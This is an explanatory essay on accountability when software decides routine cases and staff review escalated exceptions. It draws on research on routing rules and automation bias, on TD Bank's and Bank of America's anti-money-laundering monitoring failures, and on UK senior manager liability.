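# Accountability when AI decides routine cases and people decide the exceptions

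## How work is divided between software and people, and what accountability requires

Banks, insurers, benefit agencies and online platforms make very large numbers of similar decisions, such as whether to clear a payment, pay a claim or remove a post. Many now let software decide most of these cases and send staff only the ones that look unusual, uncertain or risky. The cases that software decides without human review form the routine stream, and those it passes to a person form the exception queue. Passing a case to a person is called escalation. A routing rule, which may be a written rule, a score or a threshold, determines which cases are escalated.

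Decades ago, chemical plants and aircraft divided work in a similar way, with automatic control in normal conditions and a human operator for abnormal ones. Much of the best thinking about the weaknesses of this arrangement comes from those industries. The practical questions are still much the same: who answers for a wrong decision, how anyone finds out that it was wrong, and whether the staff still understand the work well enough to step in.

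### The path of a case

To claim on insurance for a leaking roof, for example, a policyholder fills in a form and uploads photographs and a builder's estimate. At intake, software turns this material into data such as the sum claimed, the age of the policy and the cause of the damage. A model then proposes an outcome (pay, pay in part or refuse) and attaches a score, which might estimate the chance of fraud or the chance that the proposal is wrong. The routing rule compares the score with a threshold. If the score falls on one side, the proposal becomes the decision and a letter goes out; otherwise, the claim waits in the exception queue until a claims handler decides it. The policyholder can appeal the result, and in the routine stream the appeal may be the first time a person reads the claim.

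In computer science, the accept-or-escalate step is a form of selective prediction, in which a system answers some cases and abstains on the rest. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, notes that the more cases a system accepts, the more errors it tends to accept. It adds that the share of cases a system escalates is not enough to judge whether a deployment is acceptable, because it doesn't show what happens to those cases afterwards. For example, five thousand claims sent to two overworked handlers all count as escalated, whether or not the handlers can review them properly.

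A person overseeing an automated system is commonly described as "in the loop" (approving each decision), "on the loop" (monitoring and stepping in on exceptions) or "over the loop" (setting objectives and reviewing aggregate performance). *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out these categories, adds that people over the loop can oversee large volumes of decisions but notice harm to individuals late. When AI decides routine cases and people decide the exceptions, people are usually in the loop for the exceptions and, at best, over the loop for everything else.

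The boundary between software's decisions and people's can also fall within a process that looks entirely human. *Meaningful human involvement*, guidance from the ICO, the UK data protection regulator, gives an example from hiring. A manager weighs a successful candidate's score, profile and answers, while another candidate is rejected by a manager who goes by a low score and clicks. Only the first candidate has had meaningful human involvement, which means review by someone with the authority, information and time to change the outcome. The second candidate's case is in substance still a routine one decided by software, even though a manager handled it.

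### Three kinds of routing rule

A fixed rule might escalate every claim above £10,000 or every patient message that mentions chest pain. Anyone can read such a rule, and it works the same way each time, but it fails on cases its writer did not foresee. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, wrote word-pattern detectors for contradictions, missing facts and danger signs in synthetic healthcare cases. The detectors caught all 30 trigger phrases and none of 30 paraphrases. The researchers had worded the paraphrases to avoid the triggers, so the result does not estimate how the detectors would perform on real messages. It does illustrate how such rules fail silently, since a patient who describes the symptom in other words stays in the routine stream. Replacing the list with a general instruction does not remove the difficulty. *Why Organizational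 Rules Fail AI* (2026) argues that telling a model to "escalate special cases" requires it to infer boundaries that the organisation has never set down.

Risk scores are more flexible. They use past cases to estimate how likely a new one is to turn out badly. A score covers only the risk it measures, so a low fraud score doesn't show that the software applied the policy correctly. The past cases are a weakness too, because an insurer knows which claims were fraudulent only among those that people chose to investigate. Statisticians call this the problem of selective labels. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on predicting heart disease, traces its formal treatment in machine learning to Lakkaraju and colleagues in 2017, and a related problem in medicine, verification bias, to Begg and Greenes in 1983. If only the patients whom doctors select get the definitive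 test, estimates of a diagnostic method's accuracy can be badly wrong. A fraud score trained on selectively investigated claims will be good at finding the kinds of fraud that investigators already looked for. The problem is worse when the people who made the earlier choices could see things that the data do not record, which *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) illustrates with judges.

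The model's own confidence is the most convenient basis for routing, since it comes with every answer and needs no separate theory of what makes a case difficult. How well it works depends on the model and on how confidence is measured. Zheng and colleagues tested five small open language models, whose average stated confidence lay between 0.83 and 0.95 whether the decision was right or wrong. A routing policy tuned on confidence alone changed none of the models' decisions, while the brittle word-pattern rules did much better on the same cases. Stronger models give a better signal. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026), whose tests included Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, found that the tenth of answers with the highest stated confidence was 90% correct, and that a new method of estimating confidence raised this to 98%. Even with the new method, the least confident fifth of answers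 contained only half of all the errors, so a rule that routed only that fifth to people would have let the other half through.

Confident errors are hard for any such rule to catch. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016) separates "known unknowns", where a model errs with low confidence, from "unknown unknowns", where it errs with high confidence. *Facility Locations Utility for Uncovering Classifier Overconfidence* (2018) gives the example of an image classifier that confidently labels light-furred dogs as cats. According to that paper, these mistakes are especially harmful because an organisation will have put the fewest safeguards around the predictions it trusts most. A confidence threshold makes this a matter of policy by exempting high-confidence cases from review.

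Adding a second model as a checker may help less than hoped. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined systems where a cheap AI judge passes its less confident verdicts to a fallback judge. Errors shared by both judges were most frequent where the cheap judge was most confident. Those verdicts never reach the fallback, and if they did, the fallback would often repeat the mistake.

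### Explaining, paying and correcting

In *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), the public-administration scholar Mark Bovens deliberately defined accountability narrowly. Under his definition, an actor must explain and justify its conduct to a forum, such as a court, regulator, parliament or superior. The forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Other writers use the word more broadly. Koppell, whom Bovens mentions, counts liability and controllability among its dimensions. For decisions divided between software and staff, it helps to distinguish between having to explain a decision, being legally liable for it, and being able to correct it.

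If the software wrongly refuses the roof claim and the policyholder complains, the handler who answers can pass on the score and any reasons the system logged. But she may be unable to justify the refusal, because she did not make the decision or weigh the evidence. Publishing how the system works would not make the insurer accountable either. Bovens treats openness as necessary for accountability but not enough on its own, because no one in particular has to examine what an organisation discloses.

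Bearing the legal cost means paying the compensation or the fine, which an insurer can do without learning how the error arose. To correct the error, someone must know that the decision was wrong and have the power to reverse it. They should also be able to change whatever produced it, so that the next claim for a leaking roof is not refused in the same way. One of these conditions can easily be met without the others. For example, a handler may be able to explain a decision that she has no authority to change, and an insurer may settle one complaint in full but leave hundreds of identical refusals standing.

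Bovens describes accountability as actors answering to a forum for what they have already done. An unseen error, meaning a wrong decision in a routine case that no person has reviewed, may never reach a forum. Accountability therefore depends a good deal on how many unseen errors there are.

### Where the errors are

Suppose an insurer receives 100,000 claims in a year. Software decides 95,000 of them and gets 1% wrong. It escalates the other 5,000 to people with a proposed outcome, which is wrong in 10% of cases.

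| | Claims | Wrong outcomes | Share of all errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine stream | 95,000 | 950 (1%) | about 66% |
| Exception queue | 5,000 | 500 (10%) | about 34% |
| Total | 100,000 | 1,450 (1.45%) | 100% |

The routing rule in this example works well, since an escalated claim is ten times as likely to be wrong as a routine one. Yet about two thirds of the errors are in the routine claims, which nobody checks. Even if the handlers caught and corrected all 500 errors in their queue, 950 wrong decisions would still go out, because there are 19 times as many routine claims as escalated ones. The error rate in the queue would have to be 19 times the routine rate for the two groups to contain equal numbers of errors.

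Real data can show a similar pattern. *Finding Errors Is Not Enough* (2026) tested models that judge whether a text is favourable or hostile to a named person or organisation. On one dataset, 13.18% of all predictions were wrong, compared with 42.22% of the least confident tenth. Errors were strongly concentrated in that tenth, but a reviewer who checked only those predictions would not see about 68% of the errors. On a second dataset, the rates were 7.60% and 33.59%, and the reviewer would not see about 56% of the errors.

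Careful tuning can help a system send more of its errors to people. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, 2026) describes a system built to predict whether the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. On 1,000 cases, the tuned version sent 96.3% of its would-be errors to human review, against 72.1% for an untuned one. Saka works for a legal-AI company and has an interest in the result. These errors could be counted because the court had already decided every case. An insurer has no such answers to check against for the claims its software paid or refused last week.

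### Why the exception queue cannot reveal the rest

At the end of the year, the insurer's records contain 5,000 reviewed claims and, if the handlers make no mistakes, 500 corrections. The records would be the same whether the error rate in the routine stream was 0.2% (190 errors), 1% (950) or 5% (4,750). A longer history of reviewed claims would only make the estimate of the error rate among those claims more precise.

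*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues, 2026) formalises the problem. For each decision *t*, let *e*ₜ equal 1 if the software is wrong and 0 if it is right, and let *H*ₜ equal 1 if a person reviews the decision and 0 otherwise. If reviewers correct every error in the decisions they review, an error gets through only when *e*ₜ(1 − *H*ₜ) equals 1. The quantity to control is the expected number of these errors divided by the expected number of all errors, which is 950 divided by 1,450 in the insurance example. But the organisation observes *e*ₜ only when *H*ₜ equals 1. Under a plain confidence threshold, nobody reviews the cases above the threshold, so the organisation never observes the errors that get through. The paper's method therefore gives every case above the threshold a small random chance of review, and its guarantee becomes useless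 as that chance approaches zero.

An analyst who plots the error rate against confidence inside the queue and extends the curve past the threshold assumes that confidence relates to error in the same way on both sides. Confident errors cast doubt on that assumption. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* shows that data of this kind can be used to identify the missing quantities under two assumptions. Among cases with the same recorded facts, selection for review must be as good as random, and every kind of case must have some chance of selection. A hard threshold gives routine cases no chance of selection, so it breaks the second assumption for all of them.

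Appeals reveal some of these cases, but the sample is skewed towards wrongful refusals, because a claimant whom the software wrongly pays has no reason to complain. Appeals also leave out people who never learn that the decision in their case was mistaken.

Even the error counts from the queue can mislead. In *Flow-by-Flow*, a theoretical paper on human review in fields such as patent examination, Naito (2026) writes the number of errors that an institution observes as *Vpd*, where *V* is the volume of cases, *p* the chance that a case contains an error and *d* the chance that the reviewer detects it. The reviewer misses the other *Vp*(1 − *d*) errors. When volume outgrows the time available for review, *d* falls. Of the 500 errors in the insurer's queue, handlers who detect 90% would record 450 corrections, while rushed handlers who detect half would record 250. On a manager's chart, that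 drop would make the software appear to have improved, even though it made the same number of errors.

### The case for dividing the work

The arrangement can still make sense, as the same example shows. Suppose the insurer has 2,500 hours a year for review. Reviewers would have a minute and a half per claim if they checked all 100,000, which is barely enough to open the file, but half an hour per claim if they checked only the 5,000 escalated ones. Those 5,000 claims contain 500 errors, whereas 5,000 picked at random from all 100,000 would contain about 73. An organisation that wants to fix as many wrong decisions as possible with a fixed staff should assign them to the cases where errors are most common.

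*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) makes the general argument that reviewing everything keeps up the appearance of equal scrutiny while reducing the scrutiny each case gets. It cites a 2025 result in which targeted escalation detected about 15% more of the true problems than blanket oversight did, at the same low rate of false alarms. Defenders can also point to the realistic alternative, since *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) observes that when AI does not check a government agency's action, often nobody does. If AI did the broad checking, people could focus on cases that are hard or raise questions of value.

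Speed and consistency are also reasons to automate. According to SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment*, the UK regulator accepts that automated tools can help employers process high volumes of applications consistently and quickly, though it also warns of the risks to candidates. Consistency also makes errors much easier to trace than scattered misjudgements by many tired handlers. A fixed program that misreads one clause will misread it for everybody, which multiplies the harm, but once someone has found the fault, the organisation can search its files for every claim affected.

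The argument holds if the routing rule finds the difficult cases, the people who receive them can decide them well, and someone would notice if either of these stopped being true. The classic doubts about automation concern the second and third conditions.

### Bainbridge's ironies

*Ironies of Automation* (Lisanne Bainbridge, 1983), which is about industrial plants and, to a lesser extent, cockpits, criticizes designers who consider human operators unreliable and automate as much as possible. They still leave the operator "the tasks which the designer cannot think how to automate". Those tasks are an arbitrary collection, and few designers had thought much about how to help anyone perform them. An exception queue is the same kind of collection, since it consists of the cases the software handles badly.

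Bainbridge argued that automating the easy parts of a job can make the hard parts harder. People lose skills they don't use, and they lose track of the current state of the process. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see what the process was doing, but an operator who takes over from an automatic system in an emergency has no such preparation. Some of this matters less in office work, where a claims handler may have days to think and can telephone the claimant. But a handler who sees only unusual claims loses familiarity with the ordinary ones, which makes it harder to judge what is unusual. Bainbridge's final irony was that the most successful systems, which rarely need intervention, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

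Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments showing that even highly motivated people cannot effectively monitor a display where very little happens for more than about half an hour. An automatic alarm must therefore do the monitoring, and she asked who would notice when the alarm itself was not working properly. In claims processing, the routing rule is the alarm. When it fails to flag a bad case, the case never reaches the reviewers' queue, and they cannot tell from the queue whether the rule missed a case or there was none to flag.

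### Automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have studied it most closely in medicine and aviation. A 2012 systematic review in a medical informatics journal, summarised in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026), found that clinicians defer to automated advice even when it is wrong. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (2026) cites a more recent randomised crossover study by Wang and colleagues, in which 40 clinicians looked for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance. Because this is a share of errors, it doesn't show whether the clinicians did better or worse overall with the AI than without it, but it does suggest that expert reviewers can fail to catch a machine's mistakes.

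The design of the queue affects how strong the bias is. An escalated claim usually arrives with the software's proposed outcome and its score. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), a position paper that extends Bainbridge's argument to AI agents, notes that people are more likely to agree with an AI system's decision if they see it before forming their own view. Hiding the proposal until the handler has reached a preliminary judgement would be one remedy, but it would sacrifice some of the speed that justified the system. Workers also need not be careless to skip checks. In a theoretical model from *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026), perfectly rational workers sometimes skip them because checking takes effort.

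### The moral crumple zone

If the person working the queue makes little difference to the outcome, they may still be blamed for it. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) used the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they had little power to control. The term comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argued that the nearest human operator in a highly automated system can come to absorb the blame, which protects the technology's reputation.

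One of her main examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Ice blocked the airspeed sensors, the autopilot could no longer work, and control passed abruptly to pilots who had spent much of their careers monitoring automatic systems. They misread the situation and stalled the aircraft. American news coverage concentrated on their confusion. The CNN report Elish quotes mentioned only in its second half that Airbus had already recognised the icing problem and begun to replace the sensors, though not yet on that aircraft. Elish also points out that, under the rules for certifying autopilots, an autopilot counts as working correctly so long as it gives the pilot the specified time to take over. If the handover itself goes wrong, only the pilot can be said to have failed. She acknowledges that automation has made flying much safer,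 and does not conclude that it is a mistake.

An exception queue closely resembles Elish's cases in one respect. An insurer could define its software as working correctly whenever it escalates a doubtful claim, and every later error would then be attributed to the handler, however little time or information the handler had. But Elish writes about public blame, mostly in the United States, and leaves legal liability aside. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The harm came to light slowly, and by the time the press reported it, inquiries had already found the manufacturer at fault. She infers that moral crumple zones tend to form immediately after a highly publicised accident.

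Most errors in a routine stream resemble the Therac-25 more than Flight 447, in that they accumulate unnoticed, with no operator at the controls when they happen. In the insurance example, handlers' names are on the 5,000 decisions in the queue but not on the 950 unseen errors, so an organisation looking for someone to blame will find a person among those who handled the queue.

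## Bank monitoring: TD Bank's unwatched payments and Bank of America's fraud filter

When a bank misses a laundered payment, hardly anyone complains, because the launderer got what he wanted and the victims of the original crime rarely know which bank handled the money. American banks must look for such payments among billions of ordinary ones, and large banks use software that passes a small fraction of cases to people. Prosecutors later worked out how much the software at TD Bank, the US retail arm of Canada's Toronto-Dominion, had never examined.

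### From payment to report

The Bank Secrecy Act, the main US law against money laundering, requires banks to report suspicious transactions of $5,000 or more to FinCEN, the Treasury's financial-crime bureau. FinCEN's *Consent Order Imposing Civil Money Penalty* (2026), issued against Bank of America, sets out the test: a bank must file a suspicious activity report if it "knows, suspects, or has reason to suspect" that, for example, the money comes from crime or the transaction has no apparent lawful purpose. The bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts. Because "reason to suspect" is enough, a bank cannot defend itself simply by showing that none of its staff were suspicious.

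The Department of Justice's *Statement Of Facts*, which TD Bank accepted when it pleaded guilty in October 2024, describes how monitoring normally works. Software checks transactions against scenarios, which are rules describing patterns associated with laundering, such as a business depositing more than a certain amount of cash within five days. When activity meets a scenario's thresholds, the software generates an alert. An analyst reviews the alert and either closes it or escalates it for further investigation or a report to FinCEN. The scenarios and thresholds are thus the routing rule, the alerts are the exception queue, and the payments that trigger no alert are the routine stream.

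Two other procedures depend on branch staff. Tellers at TD could send the compliance department an internal referral about anything unusual. They also had to complete a report on every cash transaction above $10,000, suspicious or not, naming the person who physically carried it out.

Most alerts are false alarms. The Bank Policy Institute, a trade group for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions for *Getting to Effectiveness* (2018). Those institutions reviewed about 16 million alerts in 2017 and filed about 640,000 suspicious activity reports, or one for every 25 alerts, which implies a false-alarm rate of roughly 96%. The rate is approximate because several alerts can lead to one report and analysts sometimes close an alert they should have pursued. The institute also has an interest in showing that the rules are burdensome.

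Even so, a rate near that level gives managers a strong reason to want fewer alerts. Every false alarm takes up analyst time that they have to budget for, while a missed launderer costs the bank nothing until someone outside finds out.

### What TD Bank's software never examined

In 2008 TD Bank began restricting the kinds of activity it screened. After about 2011 its system covered no domestic transfers through the automated clearing house, the network that carries much of America's payroll and bill payments. It also left out most cheques and transfers between TD accounts. According to the Department of Justice, 92% of transactions went unmonitored between January 2018 and April 2024. These 14.6 billion transactions were worth more than $18.3 trillion, 74% of the total value.

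The analysts who reviewed alerts could not catch suspicious payments that the bank didn't monitor. If suspicious payments had been spread evenly across all transactions, analysts who never made a mistake could have caught at most 8% of them. The true share is unknown because the unmonitored payments included both lower-risk and higher-risk types. Some suspicious payments in the monitored 8% would also have escaped, because a payment had to match a scenario before anyone saw it. A manager who checked the analysts' work on their alerts could have found it excellent without learning anything about the other 92% of transactions.

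From 2014 to late 2022 the bank added no scenarios and removed at least nine. It had no scenario for a sudden change in a customer's behaviour, which is a standard warning sign, and it applied the same dollar thresholds to a sole trader as to a Fortune 500 company. In 2011 the bank switched off several scenarios for large cash deposits by businesses so that it could test and recalibrate them, then left them off for eleven years.

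TD monitored Zelle, a person-to-person payment service, in name only. The bank introduced Zelle in 2017 and in August 2020 added it to two monitoring scenarios designed for wire transfers. These flagged personal customers who received more than $10,000 or sent more than $9,000 within five days. But TD capped personal Zelle activity at $10,000 over 30 days, so customers could hardly ever trigger the scenarios. In July 2021, TD executives told the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, that Zelle was subject to "scenario based monitoring", which was literally true. But customers sent over $75 billion through Zelle during the period the plea covers, almost all of it unmonitored.

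Cost explains much of this. Senior executives expected every department to keep its budget the same from year to year, a policy known inside the bank as the "flat cost paradigm". Spending on the US anti-money-laundering programme was lower in the 2021 financial year than in 2018, while TD Bank's profits rose by about 26%. When executives met in August 2019 to find savings, they postponed a project to develop scenarios because it meant "new data and a lot of work effort". The few changes they made to existing scenarios were almost all meant to reduce the number of alerts.

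### The three laundering networks

Three money laundering networks moved more than $600 million through TD Bank. They exploited different weaknesses, and in two cases employees recognised the problem long before the bank acted.

Da Ying Sze, whom branch staff knew as David, ran the largest operation. Between January 2018 and February 2021 he and his associates moved about $474 million, mostly by depositing cash in accounts held in other people's names and quickly withdrawing it by bank cheque or wire. He sometimes deposited more than $1 million in a day, and he gave employees gift cards worth over $57,000. Tellers could see what was happening. When one employee asked in February 2021 how this was not money laundering, a colleague in the back office replied, "oh it 100% is".

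Some of them filed referrals, but the team that received these was understaffed and had a backlog. In August 2020, a vice president approved a procedure that let the team tell branches to stop sending referrals about customers they had already reported, unless the activity changed or continued beyond 60 days. Several employees took this to mean that the bank accepted the risk. The head of the US programme received monthly figures that singled out the network's purchases of bank cheques, but she did not read them closely because she wrongly assumed that other executives were receiving them too. The bank eventually reported the network to FinCEN, but the reports left out David and about 30% of the suspicious activity.

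Another network posed as a wholesale jewellery business and moved about $123 million between March 2021 and March 2023. It deposited over $122 million in cash in a single account without triggering an automated alert. One of the cash scenarios that TD had switched off in 2011 would have produced about 161 alerts on that account in the first 13 months, and another 271 on business accounts controlled by David's network. Branch staff had filed two referrals, but the bank reported the jewellery network only after law enforcement contacted it in April 2022, by which time nearly $120 million had gone through.

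The remaining network deposited money in US accounts and withdrew it from ATMs in Colombia. Five branch employees took bribes to open accounts and issue debit cards for schemes of this kind, which moved about $39 million. The bank's own analysts did find this pattern in 2019, when a new intelligence team identified 74 suspicious accounts, noticed that many of the transactions clustered around particular branches, and recommended investigating whether insiders were helping. Over the next eighteen months the bank adopted none of the team's recommendations, partly to protect the "customer experience". Total withdrawals in Colombia from TD accounts, not all of them criminal, rose from $28.6 million in 2018 to $151.8 million in 2021.

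Better monitoring scenarios would have exposed the jewellery business sooner. For the other two networks, the larger failure came after people had noticed something. An organisation can lose the benefit of a well-designed routing rule if it discourages staff from reporting what the software misses.

### Who knew, and who paid

TD's leaders knew about the weaknesses. The OCC told the bank in 2013 that it needed procedures for developing new scenarios, and internal auditors found the same gap seven years later. Outside consultants identified problems in 2018, 2019 and 2021. The boards heard about the auditors' findings and some of the regulators' concerns. Senior compliance executives also knew that the software did not cover domestic transfers and cheques, and in 2019 the group's chief anti-money-laundering officer wrote of a "historical underspend" on compliance.

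TD Bank's penalties totaled about $3 billion, according to BankersOnline's *TD Bank to pay $3 billion and restrict growth for BSA/AML deficiencies*. IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), a copy of the Justice Department's announcement, puts the criminal fine and forfeiture at about $1.89 billion. The bank also had to accept an independent monitor for three years. The OCC (2024) added a $450 million penalty and a limit on the bank's growth, and the limit may matter more to shareholders than a fine. Other regulators' penalties made up the rest.

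Individual executives have faced much lighter consequences. Only the companies pleaded guilty, and the plea documents identify the most senior compliance staff only by labels such as Individual-1. The bank took back bonuses from its chief executive and others, and prosecutors reduced its fine by the same amount. Argentieri put that amount at about $2 million (*Principal Deputy Assistant Attorney General Nicole M. Argentieri Delivers Remarks*), roughly a tenth of one per cent of the criminal penalty.

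Lower-level employees have been sentenced to prison. Two former mid-level employees were sentenced in July 2026 for helping to move nearly half a billion dollars (Ni, 2026, *Ex-TD Bank employees sentenced in money-laundering scheme*). A former employee of a Florida branch pleaded guilty to laundering about $4.8 million in return for small bribes (Appel, 2026, *Former Florida TD Bank employee admits laundering millions for Colombian criminals*).

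None of this is a finding that an executive is personally liable, though a civil claim could still produce one. BNN Bloomberg's *Ontario court certifies class-action suit against TD Bank regarding money laundering* (2026) reports that several senior leaders are defendants, including the former chief executive Bharat Masrani. Certification allows the claim to proceed on behalf of a group but does not decide whether anyone is liable. The repairs were still unfinished more than two years after the plea, according to BNN Bloomberg's *U.S. remediation efforts remain a priority for TD Bank* (2026).

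Elish's moral crumple zone, in which innocent operators are blamed for a system they could not control, fits this case poorly. The branch employees whom prosecutors pursued had taken part in the laundering. The plea held the bank responsible for limiting and underfunding its monitoring system, and did not blame the analysts who worked through the alerts. But the executives responsible for the budget and the monitoring scenarios faced no comparable personal penalty.

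### Bank of America's filter on benefit cards

Bank of America had the opposite problem with its unemployment-benefit cards. During the pandemic, the bank paid benefits for several states onto prepaid debit cards, while fraud against unemployment programmes was widespread. A cardholder who found money missing could report an unauthorised transaction, and federal law required the bank to investigate.

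In July 2022 the OCC and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued orders against Bank of America over its handling of cardholders' fraud reports. The CFPB found that, from autumn 2020 until mid-2021, the bank had replaced reasonable investigations with an automated fraud filter. If the filter flagged a report, the bank denied it and often froze the cardholder's account. Some honest claimants who had already lost money to a thief then lost access to the rest of their benefits. The CFPB fined the bank $100 million and the OCC fined it $125 million. The bank also had to compensate cardholders, which the CFPB expected to cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

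At TD, a flag only sent a case to an analyst, so a false alarm wasted some of the analyst's time. On Bank of America's benefit cards, the flag itself decided the case, so a false alarm harmed the customer. Those customers knew at once that something was wrong. They complained, and some sued.

Bank of America used its filter for less than a year, while TD's gaps lasted more than a decade. The comparison is not entirely fair, because regulators had known for years that TD's monitoring was weak, and launderers work hard to avoid notice. But it suggests that errors surface sooner when they hurt someone who can recognise them.

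Complaints are still a poor substitute for checking. The reports the filter rejected were themselves complaints, so the bank had automated the channel customers would normally use to correct its mistakes.

### Testing just below the threshold

A bank can look for missed cases without waiting for someone to complain. In below-threshold testing, analysts investigate a sample of cases that fell just short of triggering an alert and count how many they would have reported.

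Suppose a scenario flags customers who deposit $10,000 or more in cash in a week, and 4% of its alerts lead to a report. Another 6,000 customers deposited between $8,000 and $10,000. Analysts investigate 200 of these customers at random and find that 10, or 5%, should have been reported. The bank has probably missed about 300 reportable cases in that band alone. The threshold is too high, because the unflagged customers in the sample warranted a report slightly more often than the flagged ones.

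TD's managers understood this method. In February 2018, another US bank settled with the Justice Department over failings that included stopping such tests. The deputy head of TD's US programme, who later became its head, contrasted that bank with her own and told an oversight committee that TD did "a lot of analysis" below each threshold. But TD had effectively stopped this testing by the beginning of that year. From 2018 to 2022 it tested the thresholds of only one of its roughly 40 US scenarios.

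Bank of America ran the tests but for years did not act on the results. The *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2026) from the SEC, the US securities regulator, concerns Merrill Lynch. Merrill is Bank of America's brokerage and relied on the bank's monitoring software. The software grouped related alerts and gave each group a risk score. Investigators looked only at groups that scored 20 or more. Alerts in groups that stayed below 20 expired after 13 months without investigation.

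The bank and Merrill regularly sampled the groups below 20. From at least April 2020, the samples showed that some of these groups would often have led to a report, sometimes more often than groups above the threshold. But the bank and Merrill did not lower the threshold until December 2023. The SEC found that Merrill had failed to file numerous reports on activity involving hundreds of millions of dollars. Merrill paid $7.5 million in June 2026 without admitting the findings. After lowering the threshold, the bank and Merrill had reviewed the old groups, and Merrill had filed many of the missing reports.

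The tests also became evidence against Merrill. The SEC concluded that, because of them, Merrill "knew, suspected or had reason to suspect" that some of the cases it ignored were reportable. A cynical manager might decide that it is safer not to test, and regulators can only counter that incentive by also punishing banks that stop testing, as they did with TD.

The OCC's *Consent Order* (2024) against Bank of America found that the bank lacked appropriate thresholds for deciding when alerts should lead to an investigation. It required the bank to test its thresholds regularly and have its models and data independently validated. For supervisors' expectations about models, it referred the bank to general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering systems. It also required the bank to identify activity outside its automated monitoring and review it by hand.

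That last requirement covers payments that never enter the system, which below-threshold testing cannot catch because they have no score. TD could have tested all 40 scenarios every year without learning anything about its unmonitored cheques. According to the law firm Miller Chevalier, FinCEN found a similar gap in 2026 at the brokerage UBSFS, which had for four years failed to properly monitor more than 61,500 foreign-currency wires worth over $10.5 billion. Below-threshold testing also misses cases far below the threshold, including any that a model wrongly scores as safe with high confidence. Finding those cases requires an audit sample from the whole routine stream.

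In October 2026 the Treasury announced penalties of more than $1.21 billion against Bank of America (U.S. Department of the Treasury, *U.S. Treasury Announces Record Enforcement Actions Against Bank of America*). The bank admitted wilful violations of the Bank Secrecy Act, although FinCEN notes that in civil cases "wilful" includes reckless disregard and does not require knowledge that the conduct was illegal. Akiva's *Major U.S. Bank Hit With $1.21 Billion In Penalties* reports that investigators found the bank had relied heavily on law-enforcement inquiries and warnings from other institutions to identify suspicious activity. TD, too, had learned about the jewellery network and its corrupt employees from the police, so at both banks outsiders were doing some of the work that the software was supposed to do.

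### Certifying the system each year

Another way to hold a bank to account is to make someone senior vouch for its monitoring. The federal rules, as FinCEN restated them in October 2026, require internal controls, independent testing, staff training, checks on customers and a designated person to run the programme day to day. They do not require an annual certificate from the board or a senior officer.

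Part 504 of the New York State financial regulator's rules, in force since 2017, requires an institution's board or a senior officer to certify by 15 April each year that, to the best of their knowledge, its monitoring complies with the rule. The institution must match its scenarios to its own risks, test the system from end to end and keep reviewing whether its thresholds and assumptions still make sense. It must also provide enough money and qualified staff. If it finds an area that needs material improvement, it must document the problem and what it is doing to fix it.

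These requirements cover much of what TD neglected, but Part 504 applies to institutions that New York charters or licenses, and TD Bank, N.A. has a federal charter. A certificate would at least have identified who was claiming that a system with no new scenarios since 2014 was adequate. It would also have made it harder for the head of the US programme to treat monitoring technology as somebody else's responsibility, as she did. The UK's senior managers regime goes further in tying responsibilities to named people.

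How much a signed certificate achieves depends on what the signatory has to find out first. Under Part 504, the board or officer is expected to review the necessary reports and opinions before certifying, but will usually depend on the compliance department to supply them. The state's original proposal included wording on criminal penalties for false certificates, which the final rule omitted. The Department of Justice said TD's programme had elements that "appeared adequate on paper", and the bank's executives had already given the OCC a literally true account of how it monitored Zelle. An officer could have signed a certificate that was true in the same literal sense, unless someone had first checked which payments the software examined.

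## Who answers in law: UK senior managers and the SCHUFA judgment

UK regulators keep a document listing the responsibilities of each senior manager at a bank or insurer. If software wrongly refuses hundreds of claims that no employee has read, the regulators can use these documents to identify the executive who must account for it. EU data protection law instead focuses on the person affected, restricting important decisions made solely by automated means. In a December 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score can itself be such a decision, even when someone at another company formally decides whether to lend.

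### How the Senior Managers Regime works

Parliament created the Senior Managers Regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had failed and regulators had penalised hardly any of the people who ran them. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other financial firms since 2019. Two regulators enforce it: the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees how firms treat their customers, and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and insurers. Senior managers need the regulators' approval before they take up their posts.

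A senior manager is liable for her firm's breach of a rule only if the regulator shows that she was responsible for the part of the business where it happened and did not take reasonable steps to prevent it. The FCA compares her with a competent manager in the same job at the time, so a bad result alone does not prove that she did anything wrong. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains that separate conduct rules require her to take reasonable steps to keep her part of the business under effective control. The regulator can fine her or ban her from the industry.

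Because the test concerns the manager's own conduct, it can apply to decisions that no employee made. In 2023 the PRA applied it to a technology failure at the British bank TSB. The bank had moved its customers' accounts to a new computer system in 2018, and many customers then had trouble using their accounts. The PRA fined TSB's former chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620 because he had not taken reasonable steps to ensure that the bank properly supervised the supplier on which the move depended.

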